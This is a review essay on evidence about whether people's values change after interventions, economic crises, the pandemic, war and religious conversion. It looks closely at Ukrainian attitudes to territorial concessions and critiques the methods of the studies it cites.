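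The donations are an impressive measure because they cost people money. The comparison between viewers is weaker, because people who sat through a programme about equality probably already cared more about equality, and those who let the telephone interrupt them may have cared less. Yakima provides a fairer comparison, but with only one town on each side, any local difference could affect the result.

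Later experiments have been smaller and better controlled. Arieli, Grant and Sagiv (2014), in *Convincing Yourself to Care About Others*, tried to make benevolence more important to 142 students in the United States and Israel. In a session of about 30 minutes, the students did exercises that brought helping others to mind and led them to explain for themselves why it matters. A control group did similar exercises about whether personality can change. The first group came to value benevolence more in all three experiments, and in one, they were also more willing to volunteer. In another, the increase was still there four weeks later.

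These changes also seem to spread to other values in Schwartz's circle. Bardi and colleagues describe a laboratory study by Gregory Maio and others in which raising or lowering one value moved related values in the same direction and opposing values in the opposite direction. This is stronger evidence for Schwartz's theory than surveys can provide, because the researchers knew which value had changed first.

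Nobody has shown that half an hour of exercises can permanently change what a person puts first. Four weeks is a short time, and a student who signs up to volunteer has not had to give up much. None of the experiments tested whether people would now refuse a trade they would once have accepted, or accept one they would once have refused.

### Migration, economic crisis and the pandemic

Larger upheavals last longer than a laboratory session, but the average change in values is often no bigger. Jan-Erik Lönnqvist and colleagues followed people of Finnish descent who moved from Russia to Finland. After the move, security and universalism became more important to them, and power and achievement less important, but a later follow-up found that these changes had partly reversed. Across the three or four samples of emigrants in one meta-analysis, values changed by an average of 0.20 to 0.22 standard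 deviations.

People did not choose to live through the global financial crisis of 2008, which reduces the problem of self-selection. *Changes in Young Europeans’ Values During the Global Financial Crisis* (Sortheix, Parker and colleagues, 2019) compared survey answers from 54,931 people aged 16 to 35 in 16 countries between 2002 and 2014. Benevolence was 0.245 standard deviations higher after the crisis, which would put the average young person after it above about 60% of those before it. The other reliable shifts were much smaller. Tradition rose by 0.08 and security by 0.06, while self-direction fell by 0.10, hedonism by 0.08 and stimulation by 0.06.

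Sortheix and colleagues expected generous welfare states to protect people from these changes. They apparently did for self-direction, which fell by 0.14 in countries with low social spending and by only 0.03 in those with high spending. But benevolence rose more where spending was high (0.32 against 0.15), a difference that was significant in only one of the two statistical models. The researchers suggest that people with some support from the state have more to spare for family and friends. Power, achievement and conformity rose sharply after the crisis in the countries with low spending and later fell back.

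Each survey questioned different people, so the results concern young people as a group and can't show that any individual changed. The effects of the crisis are also difficult to separate from trends already under way. The main model included one term for the years after the crisis and a separate term for each survey round. Since the first term is the sum of the terms for the last three rounds, including both does not remove an existing trend.

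The COVID-19 pandemic allowed researchers to follow individuals through a crisis. Vecchione (2022), in *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy*, surveyed 187 people in July 2020, when infections had fallen, and again in November, at the height of the second wave. On average, none of the four clusters of values changed. But individuals differed significantly in how they changed, and conservation rose more among the 44 people whose finances had worsened since the pandemic began. That group is small, and the study started after the shock of the first lockdown, by which time people may already have adjusted.

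According to Vecchione's summary, panels that began before the pandemic found average changes in values. In Australia, conservation values had risen by April 2020 and then fell slightly by the end of the year. Openness to change fell and recovered completely, but self-transcendence continued to decline. All these changes were larger among people who worried more about infection. Two weeks into Poland's first lockdown, people placed more value on security and caring for others, but most of that increase had disappeared two weeks later. Some other changes lasted at least that long, including greater concern for following rules and more tolerance of people who are different.

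Similarly, security became more important to Finnish adolescents and students after the attacks of 11 September 2001, then later returned to its earlier level. A threat may make people value safety more for as long as they feel threatened, as the adaptation process would predict. Whether that counts as a change in values depends partly on the definition. Bardi and Goodwin count any change in a person's score as real, even a temporary one. On a stricter definition, a person who cares more about safety during an epidemic and less afterwards might have had the same priorities throughout and applied them to different circumstances.

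### Do events change people more than time does?

Pop and David (2026), in *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?*, combined 35 studies to estimate how much different events change values. They expressed each change as Hedges' g, the difference between the averages before and after the event, divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. The table gives their significant results, with a dash where they reported none for a cluster.

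| Event | Self-transcendence | Conservation | Self-enhancement | Openness to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage of time alone | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Education | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Emigration | – | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Economic or political upheaval | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Deliberate intervention | 0.51 | – | 0.50 | – |
| War or terrorist attack | – | 0.94 | – | – |

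All the figures are positive, even for clusters on opposite sides of the circle, such as conservation and openness to change. Emigration could hardly have made people care more about both, relative to their other values. Pop and David set out to test for change in any direction, and the figures only make sense as the size of a change, whether up or down. They nevertheless describe some of the figures as increases and conclude that war makes people more attached to security and tradition, which may be true, but the positive numbers in this table aren't evidence for it.

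Ignoring direction also means that the average can't come out at zero, even if nothing has happened. Suppose that n people answer the same questionnaire twice, that their true average doesn't change, and that their two scores correlate at r. The average size of the difference that chance alone would produce is about

0.8 × √(2(1 − r) / n).

With 50 people and a correlation of .6, that is 0.10, half the effect the table gives for emigration. The problem would be much smaller in large samples, but some of the studies had fewer than 50 participants.

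The first row matters most for interpreting the others. When researchers measured people again later, or compared people of different ages, values differed by 0.28 to 0.46, as much as after most of the events. Emigrants seem to have changed less than people who had experienced no particular event. Presumably the studies of time covered longer periods, but Pop and David did not adjust for the length of each study. They acknowledge that time could explain part of every other effect. Subtracting one row from another would not correct for this, because two changes of the same size may have gone in opposite directions.

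Only war, economic upheaval and deliberate interventions clearly have larger effects than the passage of time, and each only for some clusters of values. The estimate for war rests on three samples, which mixed children with adults and war with terrorism. The article gives its standard error as 5.847, but that is the Z value from another column. The printed variance of 0.026 implies a standard error of about 0.16, which fits the published confidence interval of 0.62 to 1.25. The effect is therefore probably not due to chance, but three samples are too few to establish how far it would hold in other wars.

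The figure of 0.79 for economic upheaval comes from only two samples and is harder to believe. The largest study in the meta-analysis had 54,931 participants, exactly as many as the study by Sortheix and colleagues, who found that no conservation value shifted by more than 0.08. Pop and David do not explain the difference. The results for interventions rest on three to six samples per cluster, and there is better evidence that the interventions caused the changes that followed, at least where the researchers used a control group. A study would need to provide the same kind of evidence for an event by also following similar people who did not live through it over the same period, and recording which way each person's values moved.

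## What does war do to people's values and to commitments they call absolute?

Pop and David's large estimate for the effect of war came from only three samples, partly because researchers rarely measure people's values just before a war starts. A few happened to do so in Israel and Ukraine. Researchers have also tracked Ukrainians' refusal to give up territory to Russia, from the first months of the full-scale invasion in 2022 to December 2026.

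### Israelis in two wars

*Value changes during war* (2025) followed 600 Jewish Israelis aged 18 to 35. They answered a questionnaire several weeks before Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, and again eight months later, during the war in Gaza. The researchers used the later version of Schwartz's theory, which separates the security of society from personal security, and freedom of action from freedom of thought.

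On average, freedom of action and achievement became less important during the war, while power over people and the security of society became more important. Schwartz's circle predicts the shift from freedom to security, since it places security opposite self-direction, but it doesn't predict that achievement would fall while power, its neighbour, rose. Perhaps war makes control over others seem necessary while leaving young people fewer chances to succeed at work or university.

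The changes also depended on who was in danger. Participants who felt more threatened themselves showed larger increases in how much they valued dominance and humility, and a larger decrease in concern for the welfare of all people. For those who saw more danger to people close to them, freedom of action lost less importance and personal security lost more. Someone who fears for a brother at the front may think less about their own safety, which would explain the larger drop in personal security.

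Unusually, this study measured values before the attack, but it had no comparison group living in peace, and two measurements can't show whether the changes will outlast the war. Participants who had rated a value highly before the war changed less on it, perhaps because they held it more firmly. But people who give an unusually high answer once tend to give a more typical one the next time, so their scores would have risen less even if the war had affected everyone equally.

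An earlier study, *Early Adolescents' Value Development at War Time* (Daniel, Fortuna and colleagues, 2013), reported much larger changes. It included 39 Israelis, with an average age of 13, from an area that Hezbollah's rockets hit during the 2006 Lebanon war. They rated their values 12 days into the war, in the middle of it, and one week and about six weeks after the ceasefire.

The researchers combined tradition, security and power into a group of "anxiety-based" values, which they expected people to turn to under threat. On a scale from −1 to 7, boys' average rating of this group rose from 3.41 to 4.05 and girls' from 3.22 to 3.76. Daniel and colleagues give effect sizes of 1.49 and 1.35 standard deviations, but they divided each rise by the spread of the first set of answers, which was much narrower than the spread of the last. Dividing by the average of the two spreads reduces the effects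 to about 1.05 and 0.91, which are still large.

The war may not have caused all of this. The adolescents had lived through 12 days of it before they first answered, so the study has no pre-war baseline. They then flew to Detroit for a four-week summer camp planned before the war. Most of the boys' increase (0.45 of the 0.64 points) came between the last two measurements, after the ceasefire. Eight of the 39 adolescents missed the final measurement, so the researchers estimated their scores.

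Conformity also fell from about 4.6 to 4.3, although it sits between tradition and security on the circle. Daniel and colleagues suggest that the adolescents had lost trust in institutions, but they didn't measure trust.

### Ukrainian averages and individuals

*Nothing Ever Happened?* combines data from two surveys of Ukrainians. The European Social Survey interviewed one group in January and February 2022, just before the invasion, and a different group in the spring of 2024. The Life in War Survey followed the same people over time.

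On average, most of Ukrainians' values and their attitudes to other groups were about the same in 2024 as before the war. But they became more attached to their own group and prayed slightly more often. Several theories predict that a severe crisis makes people more attached to their own group, and also more conservative and more attached to conformity and tradition. Trust in the country's institutions and satisfaction with the government rose in 2022, then largely fell back by late 2024.

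Individuals were much less stable. For most questions, people's pre-war answers predicted their wartime answers poorly, and roughly as many people moved up as down. This resembles the invented example of Ruth, Omar, Lena and Tom, whose opposite changes cancelled out.

But some of this movement is probably noise, as in Leijen and colleagues' Dutch panel, because careless answers are about as likely to rise as to fall. To show that war made Ukrainians change more than they otherwise would have, researchers would need to compare them with people who answered the same questions twice in peacetime.

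The averages that did change mostly concerned the nation and its place in Europe. Verdoes's *What Are the Consequences of the Russian Invasion on Ukrainian Society?* used the same European surveys and found that emotional attachment to Ukraine rose by 0.8 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Agreement that the country needs loyalty to its leaders rose by almost a point on a scale from 0 to 4. The share of people who felt close to a political party fell from 34% to 11%, and the share who would vote to join the European Union rose from 68% to 83%. Attachment and loyalty barely changed in Norway, Hungary and Slovakia over the same period, so a Europe-wide trend probably isn't the cause.

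These findings are compatible with stable values. After an army invades, a woman may care about security as much as before but decide that it now requires loyalty to the country's leaders.

The Israeli and Ukrainian results are harder to reconcile, because the average Israeli participant's values did shift. The Israelis were young adults, and eight months is shorter than the two years between the European surveys. If Ukrainians' values shifted in 2022 and then recovered, as their trust in institutions did, a survey in 2024 would have missed the change.

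### Choosing between ways to fight

People may become more or less willing to compromise on a particular issue without changing their basic values. Dill, Howlett and Muller-Crepon used a conjoint experiment with 1,160 people in July 2022 to study how Ukrainians think about compromise with Russia (*At any cost*, 2024). They repeated it with 2,580 people in December 2024 and January 2025 (*Do Ukrainians still prefer self-defense against Russia at any cost?*, 2026).

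Respondents imagined that President Zelensky and his team were considering different strategies for the war, and chose one strategy from each of four pairs. In the second round, half the respondents saw the original version, which covered the next three months. The other half saw a version that covered a year and had much higher costs.

| Feature | Best level | Middle level | Worst level |
|---|---|---|---|
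| Territory | No concessions | Recognise Crimea as part of Russia | Recognise Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk as part of Russia |
| Political outcome | Russian troops leave and Ukraine may join the EU and NATO | Russian troops leave but Ukraine stays neutral and can join neither | A ceasefire and a Russian-controlled government in Kyiv |
| Civilian deaths | 6,000 | 12,000 | 24,000 |
| Military deaths, three-month version | 6,000 | 12,000 | 24,000 |
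| Military deaths, one-year version | 40,000 | 80,000 | 160,000 |
| Risk of a Russian nuclear strike, three-month version | 0% | 5% | 15% |
| Risk of a Russian nuclear strike, one-year version | 5% | 10% | 45% |

In 2022, respondents chose strategies that conceded all three regions 20 percentage points less often than strategies with no concession, averaged over all the other features.

### Refusing or weighing?

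Dill and colleagues tested whether people weigh the costs of fighting against what it achieves, or refuse certain outcomes whatever the cost. They reasoned that people who weigh the two would tolerate more deaths for a better result, so an increase in deaths should put them off less when a strategy keeps all of Ukraine's territory than when it gives up three regions. In the second round, they found no significant difference of this kind for territory (p = .35) or for the political outcome (p = .60).

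But people who weigh lives against territory could produce the same result. In a weighted sum, a thousand extra deaths lower a strategy's total by the same amount however much territory Ukraine keeps. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that a good outcome makes deaths more acceptable, but not against the broader idea that people trade lives for territory.

The researchers' next comparison is more informative. In some pairs, the two strategies had the same territorial and political outcome, so even someone who refused all concessions could choose the less costly one. When the outcomes differed, that person would ignore the costs. Respondents' choices came close to this pattern. Each cost changed their choices by less than 6 points when the outcomes differed, and costs mattered significantly more when the outcomes were the same (p < .001). Still, someone who gave territory a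 very high weight would behave in much the same way, because a difference in territory would usually outweigh any difference in deaths.

The one-year version helps separate these possibilities. It multiplied military deaths by nearly seven, which should have pushed some people past their limit if they had one in that range, but the results hardly changed. The effect of the highest nuclear risk grew by only 4 points, although the risk itself tripled from 15% to 45%.

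This suggests that few people had a limit in that range, but the questionnaire also described the three levels of deaths as about half, the same as, and twice the number so far. "So far" meant the first three months of the full-scale war in the three-month version and the whole period since the invasion in the one-year version. Respondents who went by "twice as many" rather than the 160,000 would have answered both versions alike, whether or not they had a limit.

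Finally, Dill and colleagues ranked the outcomes people most wanted to avoid. They started with pairs in which only one strategy led to a Russian-controlled government. In the second round, 76% of respondents to the three-month version and 77% of respondents to the one-year version avoided that strategy. They then set aside Russian control and looked at territory. In the remaining choices, 65% chose to keep all territory regardless of the costs.

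These percentages don't directly show how many people refuse absolutely, because someone choosing at random would avoid a concession half the time. Suppose a share q of people always keep all the territory, and everyone else is equally likely to choose either strategy. The share who choose full territory is then

q + (1 − q) / 2,

so a result of 65% means that q is 30%. The same calculation gives 52% to 54% for people who always reject Russian control. If the others lean towards keeping territory, as many surely do, the true share of absolute refusers is lower. If some refusers answer carelessly, it is higher.

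Dill and colleagues conclude that Ukrainians reject Russian control categorically. Their results also fit a population in which about half would never accept Russian control and the rest weigh it against other things.

### What changed in two and a half years

All the main measures of resistance fell between the two rounds.

| Measure | July 2022 | December 2024 to January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of conceding Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk | −20 points | About −12 points |
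| Effect of a Russian-controlled government | −36 points | About −31 points |
| Share who avoided Russian control when they could | 79% | 76% to 77% |
| Share who insisted on full territory once Russian control was off the table | 72% | 65% |

By the same simple calculation, the share of absolute refusers on territory fell from 44% to 30%. The effects of high military deaths and high nuclear risk grew by 2 to 5 points, though the change for deaths could be due to chance (p = .07 in one version and .22 in the other). Dill and colleagues attribute most of the fall from 72% to 65% to greater concern about military deaths and nuclear escalation. So some people may care about territory as much as they did in 2022 but care more about the lives lost fighting for it.

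A conjoint experiment states the result of each strategy, so people's confidence in victory should have little effect on which one they choose. This is an important advantage because someone who has lost confidence in victory might accept a concession without valuing territory any less. According to a poll that Dill and colleagues cite, the share of Ukrainians who believed that their country would win fell from 97% at the start of the invasion to 88% by the end of 2024.

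However, the experiment listed deaths under each strategy only for the next three months or year. A respondent might have expected Russia to attack again from any land it gained, or to kill people who lived there. Re: Russia's *Space for Compromise and The Nature of Intransigence* (2024) describes a 2024 poll in which 36% of those who opposed concessions thought Russia's real aim was to destroy the Ukrainian nation physically, and 32% thought it was to destroy Ukrainian identity. Many of these people could have expected the strategy with the fewest listed deaths to cause the most deaths in the long run. They might reject it "at any cost" because they were weighing harms that the experiment left out.

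In both rounds, people the war had personally affected more were less opposed to concessions, particularly in eastern Ukraine and the regions that Russia invaded first. They reacted to deaths and nuclear risk much as everyone else did. People who strongly trusted the president or considered victory extremely important were more opposed to concessions, and ethnic Russians were less opposed. Attitudes did not change more in places with more shelling. Dill and colleagues point out that they questioned different people in each round, so some individuals may have hardened while others softened.

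Mikhail Alexseev and Serhii Dembitskyi did follow individuals, and published their results in 2025 with PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars. They added up each person's losses in the war, including injuries, deaths of relatives or friends, lost property and displacement, and found no significant link with views on territory. People with a medium level of stress were keener to regain all of Ukraine's land than those with the least stress. The pattern in Dill and colleagues' data came mainly from particular regions, so it may partly reflect regional differences that existed before the invasion.

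Alexseev and Dembitskyi also interviewed the same people before and after two summits in August 2025, when President Trump met first Vladimir Putin and then Zelensky and European leaders. Average support for trying to negotiate an end to the war rose from 3.45 to 3.77 on a 5-point scale. Among the 159 people who answered an unchanged question about territory, support for partial concessions rose by about 7 points, to 27%. The share of all respondents who wanted every territory back hardly changed (52% before and 49% after). The summits probably made a negotiated peace seem more realistic, since it seems unlikely that people reordered their values in a few days.

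### Four years of polls

The Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS) has asked about territorial concessions since May 2022. Its *Readiness of the Ukrainian Population for Territorial Concessions* gives the exact wording. Interviewers phoned people, read out two statements in random order and asked which they agreed with more. One was that Ukraine may give up some of its territories to achieve peace as quickly as possible and keep its independence. The other was that it should never give up any territory, even if this prolongs the war and threatens independence.

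The second statement resembles Baron's test for a protected value, but the trade-off is between territory and peace and independence, not between territory and money. For most people, this makes the choice closer to a tragic trade-off than a taboo one.

The table combines KIIS's results from five accounts: *58% of Ukrainians are against territorial concessions*, Re: Russia, *50% of Ukrainians are not ready for territorial concessions*, Interfax-Ukraine's *Most Ukrainians oppose territorial concessions in war with Russia* (2025), and UNN's *More than half of Ukrainians oppose territorial concessions to Russia*. A dash means none of them gives a figure.

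| When | Never give up territory | May give up some territory |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to May 2023 | 82–87% | 8–10% |
| End of 2023 | – | 19% |
| February 2024 | – | 26% |
| May 2024 | 55% | 32% |
| October 2024 | 58% | 32% |
| December 2024 | 51% | 38% |
| February to March 2025 | 50% | 39% |
| May to June 2025 | 52% | 38% |
| Autumn 2025 | 54% | 38% |
| November to December 2025 | 53% | 33% |

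Nearly all the change came between the middle of 2023, when Ukraine's summer offensive failed, and the end of 2024. If exhaustion were the main cause, refusal should have kept falling in 2025. The timing fits better with people changing their minds about what their army could achieve.

Ukrainians' support for fighting on fell much further than their refusal to give up land. According to Gallup polls described in Russia Matters' *Polls Show Ukrainians Increasingly Want End to War*, 73% wanted to fight until victory in 2022, but only 24% did in 2025. Many evidently wanted negotiations and still said Ukraine should never give up territory.

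The polls also changed much more than the conjoint results. Between the summer of 2022 and December 2024, refusal in the polls fell by more than 30 points, while the share who insisted on full territory in the experiment fell by 7 and the estimate of absolute refusers fell by 14. This is probably partly because poll respondents could consider their doubts about winning, whereas the experiment told participants how each strategy would end. The poll also doesn't mention official recognition, which every concession in the experiment required. Fear of sounding disloyal may matter too, since poll respondents had to tell a stranger on the phone, while participants in at least the second round of the experiment entered their choices on a tablet without the interviewer's involvement.

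### What the deal includes

People asked in general terms about giving up territory have to imagine what Ukraine would receive in return. In June 2024, KIIS described three possible deals, all of which left some land under Russian control. Re: Russia gives the results.

| Deal | Acceptable, if only barely | Completely unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Russia keeps everything it occupies, and Ukraine joins the EU but not NATO | 38% | 54% |
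| Russia keeps everything it occupies, and Ukraine joins both | 47% | 38% |
| Ukraine regains the Zaporizhzhia and Kherson regions and joins both | 57% | About a third |

A month earlier, 55% had said that Ukraine should never give up any territory. If all of them had meant it literally, at least 55% should have rejected each deal. Some probably made an exception, like Baron and Leshner's students. Others may not count Russian control as giving up territory if Ukraine never recognises it. UNN reports that in late 2025, 39% would accept a ceasefire along the front line without recognition, but only 25% would officially recognise some territories as Russian. Recognition would not move the front line, so people seem to care about its symbolism as well as the land.

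Security matters at least as much. In August 2024, the Razumkov Centre, another Ukrainian pollster, asked about a peace agreement that would guarantee lasting protection from Russia but leave part of Ukraine under Russian control. The question didn't mention NATO, and 61% of respondents rejected the agreement. According to Re: Russia, 60% also believed that Russia would attack again whatever the terms.

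KIIS has since tested the role of guarantees in a randomised experiment. Anton Grushetskyi, its executive director, describes the latest round in *Opinions and views of Ukrainians on issues of war and peace*. Between 21 November and 2 December 2026, interviewers phoned 1,026 people and read each person one of three versions of a deal in which Ukraine gives Russia all of Donbas (Donetsk and Luhansk).

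| What the respondent heard | Completely unacceptable | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and Europe guarantee Ukraine's security, with no details | 61% | 33% |
| Ukraine withdraws first, and the American guarantees exclude troops, air defence and free weapons | 75% | 19% |
| Western troops deploy first and must repel any new Russian attack | 51% | 42% |

Each version was heard by only 320 to 355 people, so each figure could be off by up to 7 points, but the 24-point gap between the two detailed versions is too large to be due to chance. The answers changed because the deals themselves were different, and someone can consistently accept a deal backed by Western troops and reject one backed by an empty promise. In McGraw and colleagues' study of outsourced Masses, by contrast, only the justification changed. Some people who rejected the best version may have accepted a deal they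 trusted more, so probably no more than about half of those polled would refuse to give up Donbas no matter what protection they were offered in return.

Alexseev and Dembitskyi found less effect when they only mentioned guarantees. After the 2025 summits, they asked three randomly chosen groups of about 150 people each about territory. One group heard the plain question, another imagined that Ukraine had NATO membership, and the third imagined that it had the same guarantees as NATO members. Neither addition consistently made people more willing to concede territory. Imagining NATO membership lowered support for freezing the front line by about 11 points, perhaps because people felt that a stronger Ukraine could hold out for more. People may also find a vague mention of guarantees less convincing than troops who have already arrived.

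Other packages have attracted majorities. bne IntelliNews' *Majority of Ukrainians back peace deal with territorial concessions if framed positively* (March 2026) reported a KIIS poll in which 61% said they would vote in a possible referendum for a deal that combined giving up Donbas with EU membership by 2027, security guarantees and reconstruction. In January, a majority had rejected handing over Donbas for guarantees alone, according to Novinite's *52% of Ukrainians Reject Giving Up Donbas, 40% Open to Concessions* (2026).

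A poll question about "concessions" in general also sounds milder than one that names a region. Ukrinform's *Чи повинна Україна йти на територіальні поступки заради миру* reports an October 2026 poll in which 56% considered territorial concessions possible in return for American and European guarantees, and 3% were ready to make them without conditions. In a KIIS poll that month, only 35% would accept giving up Donbas for such guarantees.

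KIIS has repeated its basic Donbas question throughout 2026. The share who called the exchange completely unacceptable rose from 52% in January to 61% in October. That rise is larger than sampling error would usually produce, and it goes against the idea that people's commitments simply wear down as a war continues. Refusal was still at 61% at the end of November, even though Grushetskyi reports that the share of people ready to endure the war for as long as necessary fell from over 60% in October to 55% in the latest poll. The Donbas question leaves out how reliable the guarantees are, so the rise during the year could reflect lower trust in the countries offering them, a stronger attachment to Donbas or both.

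### Who is missing from wartime samples

These studies all leave out people whose views may differ from those of the people surveyed. The latest KIIS poll excluded residents of occupied areas and Ukrainians who have left the country since the invasion. Dill and colleagues interviewed only in unoccupied areas, and the 2024 European survey also left out government-controlled places that the organisers considered unsafe. No later survey can include the people who have died in the war.

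OSW's *A grim reality and a brighter future* (2026) explains that soldiers at the front are also largely missing. Many of them oppose territorial concessions and want to keep fighting, and they may include many of the "devoted actors" Atran describes. Leaving them out makes the population look more willing to compromise than it is.

Fear of sounding unpatriotic probably has the opposite effect. OSW describes a KIIS survey in which trust in Zelensky was 61% when people gave their own opinion, but 53% when they answered for an acquaintance. People may guess wrongly about their acquaintances, but the gap suggests that some respondents hide their doubts. Re: Russia adds that people who disagree with the official position may be more likely to refuse an interview.

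These biases can distort trends as well as totals. If 10% of respondents always concealed their willingness to compromise, the polls would overstate refusal but still measure changes in it correctly. But concessions were a much more ordinary topic in 2024 than in 2022. Some people may have been willing to give up territory from the start and only later felt able to say so, in which case part of the measured fall in refusal reflects greater candour. Changes in who can answer could also distort the trend, since people have continued to leave the country, join the army and die.

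Interviewing the same people privately over time would solve much of this, but it is hard to do in a war. Dill and colleagues consider it ethically doubtful to collect panel data in Ukraine now. Alexseev and Dembitskyi do run a panel, but they didn't ask about ceding land that Ukraine still holds, because they feared respondents would refuse to answer or even leave the study. This makes it especially hard to learn whether the people most offended by a concession would ever accept it.

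## What do religious conversion and loss of faith change?

Paloutzian, Richardson and Rambo (1999), in *Religious Conversion and Personality Change*, compared research on conversion with research on personality. They concluded that conversion has little effect on basic traits, such as how outgoing or anxious someone is, but can greatly change a person's goals, purposes, values and sense of identity. Converts often say that their whole lives changed. A shy person who converts will probably stay shy, but may give up drinking, break with their family or leave a well-paid job to work for a church.

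A convert's values may also have suited the religion all along. Bardi and Goodwin's police recruits and students arrived with values that already fitted their new surroundings, and the same could be true of people who join a church. To distinguish this from a change in values, researchers need to know what believers typically value and what converts valued before they converted.

### What religious people value

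Saroglou, Delpierre and Dernelle (2004), in *Values and religiosity*, combined 21 samples from 15 countries, totaling 8,551 people, mostly Christians but also some Jews and Muslims. More religious people valued tradition much more (r = .45) and conformity somewhat more (r = .23). They valued hedonism, stimulation and self-direction less (r = −.30 to −.24). The links with the other five values were weak. Saroglou and Craninx (2021), in *Religious Moral Righteousness Over Care*, describe the same pattern across 42 samples and more than 22,000 people.

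The link with tradition is partly built into the questionnaire, because the Schwartz Value Survey counts being "devout" as part of tradition. The link is weaker without that item but doesn't disappear.

Saroglou and Craninx also found that religious people tend to judge actions by fixed rules rather than by outcomes. Conversion might therefore make people treat more of their values as absolute. This would matter a lot for the study of sacred values, but the prospective studies of converts did not test it.

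### Why converts' memories are unreliable

Most of what people believe about conversion comes from converts' own accounts. These often follow a familiar plot, summed up by the line "I once was lost, but now am found" in "Amazing Grace". Converts learn this plot from other believers, and their new beliefs change how they see their past. A man who now considers ambition sinful may remember himself as more ambitious than he was.

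In a 1982 study by Chana Ullman, 80% of converts to four religions reported emotional turmoil before they converted. In *Personality change following religious conversion* (2011), Halama and Lačná had 60 Slovak converts rate themselves as they were now and as they remembered being before conversion. The converts thought they had become calmer, more outgoing, more agreeable and more conscientious. The researchers also asked people close to the converts, but friends and relatives have usually heard the convert's own account of the change, which may influence their answers.

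In a prospective study, researchers avoid this problem by questioning people before anyone knows who will convert. Such studies are expensive because conversion is rare, and researchers must follow hundreds of people to end up with a few dozen converts.

### Following people before they convert

*In Search of the Psychological Antecedents and Consequences of Christian Conversion*, by Hui, Cheung and colleagues, followed 455 Chinese people who were not Protestants at the start. About three years later, 46 had become Protestants, 44 of whom had previously had no religion. The researchers compared these converts with 92 people who were Christians throughout and 92 who never were, matched for sex, age, education and income. The average age was about 24.

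Before conversion, future converts did not differ significantly from the others in personality or values. The number of major events in their lives and the religiousness of their friends made no clear difference. The only reliable predictor was believing that only one religion is true. People who believed this had about 19 times the odds of converting, but that figure is very imprecise because there were so few converts. The printed test statistic implies a plausible range of about 4 to 100. Some people who held this belief may already have been partly persuaded that Christianity was the true religion.

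Hui and colleagues conclude that there is little support for selection, but their study could easily have missed a modest amount of it. A comparison of 46 people with 92 will often miss a difference smaller than half a standard deviation, and the future converts' conformity scores were already midway between those of the Christians and the non-believers.

The table sets the changes in the converts' values beside the links that Saroglou and colleagues found.

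| Value | Correlation with religiosity | What happened among converts |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition | .45 | Rose |
| Conformity | .23 | Fell |
| Benevolence | .14 | Rose, while it fell in both other groups |
| Security | .07 | No clear difference from the other groups |
| Universalism | −.09 | No clear difference |
| Power | −.09 | Little change, while it rose among non-believers |
| Achievement | −.11 | Fell more steeply than in the other groups |
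| Self-direction | −.24 | No clear difference |
| Stimulation | −.26 | No clear difference |
| Hedonism | −.30 | No clear difference |

The rise in benevolence was moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations of the individual changes (calculated from the published test statistics). Converts also became less anxious and less stressed than the comparison groups. Their personalities changed no differently from those of the comparison groups, which fits what Paloutzian and colleagues concluded. Emotional stability improved in all three groups, so a convert who remembered becoming calmer would have been right, but people who had not converted became calmer too.

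The converts did not simply turn into typical believers. They showed no clear loss in the three values that religious people most often rank low, and they moved away from Christians on conformity. Hui and colleagues suggest that someone who joins a church in a secular society has to be willing to stand out, and that conformity may recover once the convert has spent time among other Christians. (One passage of their discussion lists conformity among the values that converts gained, which contradicts their own results.)

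Poor measurement may explain some of the missing changes. Answers to the hedonism questions were very inconsistent with each other (a Cronbach's alpha of .30, where 1 would be perfect consistency), so real changes would be hard to detect. The tradition scale was nearly as unreliable (.35), and converts may have scored higher on it partly because they now called themselves devout. The groups differed significantly in how five of the ten values changed, but only the result for tradition would remain significant after a strict correction for testing ten values at once.

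The researchers also measured values only at the beginning and end of the study. Someone who started going to church with a friend might have come to care more about helping others long before she decided to call herself a Christian. If so, her new values may have led to her conversion, even though they didn't appear in her answers to the first questionnaire.

More frequent surveys would help separate the periods before, during and after conversion. *Psychological change before and after religious conversion and deconversion* (Bleidorn, Lenhausen and colleagues, 2024) did this with eleven waves of a Dutch panel of about 20,000 people, but it measured religious beliefs and practices, personality and well-being rather than Schwartz's values. The direct evidence that conversion changes value priorities therefore comes mostly from 46 young Chinese Protestants.

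### Do believers' values keep changing?

If religion shapes values, believers should keep changing after they join. In *Causal relationship between religiosity and value priorities*, Chan, Lau and colleagues followed 695 people from the same research project for three years. Christians ended up higher on tradition than non-believers with the same starting score, and lower on hedonism, self-direction and security. Chan and colleagues take this as a sign that religion alters these four values.

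There is a simpler explanation. Suppose a Christian and a non-believer give tradition the same score in the first survey. Christians usually score much higher, so the Christian's answer was probably unusually low for him, and next time he will tend to score higher even if his values haven't changed. With no real change in either group, the gap that remains after adjusting for the first score is about

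original gap × (1 − reliability),

where reliability is the share of the variation within each group that reflects lasting differences between people. In the full sample, Christians scored 1.14 points higher on tradition. A reliability of .70 would leave a gap of 0.34 points, which is what Chan and colleagues found. Reliabilities between about .48 and .74 would produce the other three results in the same way, and those are ordinary figures for a questionnaire repeated after three years.

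Hui and colleagues' converts started at about the same level of tradition and benevolence as the non-believers, so this problem hardly affects the rises in those two values. That is one reason to trust the smaller study more.

Chan and colleagues also tested whether people's values affect their later religiousness. Among Christians, those who cared more about benevolence later reported a closer relationship with God and a stronger commitment to helping others. An earlier New Zealand study by Chris Sibley and Joseph Bulbulia, which Chan and colleagues summarise, found that people who cared less about openness to change came to identify more strongly with their religion a year later. Values may therefore influence how devout people become even if they don't predict who converts, though imperfect measurement could also produce these results.

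### What remains after people leave

Daryl Van Tongeren and colleagues argue in *Religious residue* that religion continues to influence people after they stop identifying with it. They compared current believers, former believers and people who had never been religious in the United States, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Hong Kong. The former believers fell between the other two groups in many of their thoughts, feelings and actions.

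Schwadel, Hardy and colleagues (2021), in *The values of religious nones, dones, and sacralized Americans*, looked for the same pattern in Schwartz's values, using four surveys that followed young Americans from adolescence to their mid-to-late twenties. According to ChurchLeaders' *Done With Religion?*, support for security, conformity, tradition and benevolence was highest among the consistently religious, lower among former believers and lowest among the never religious. Gayman (2021), in *‘Residue effect’*, reports that former evangelicals had kept the most of their conservation values.

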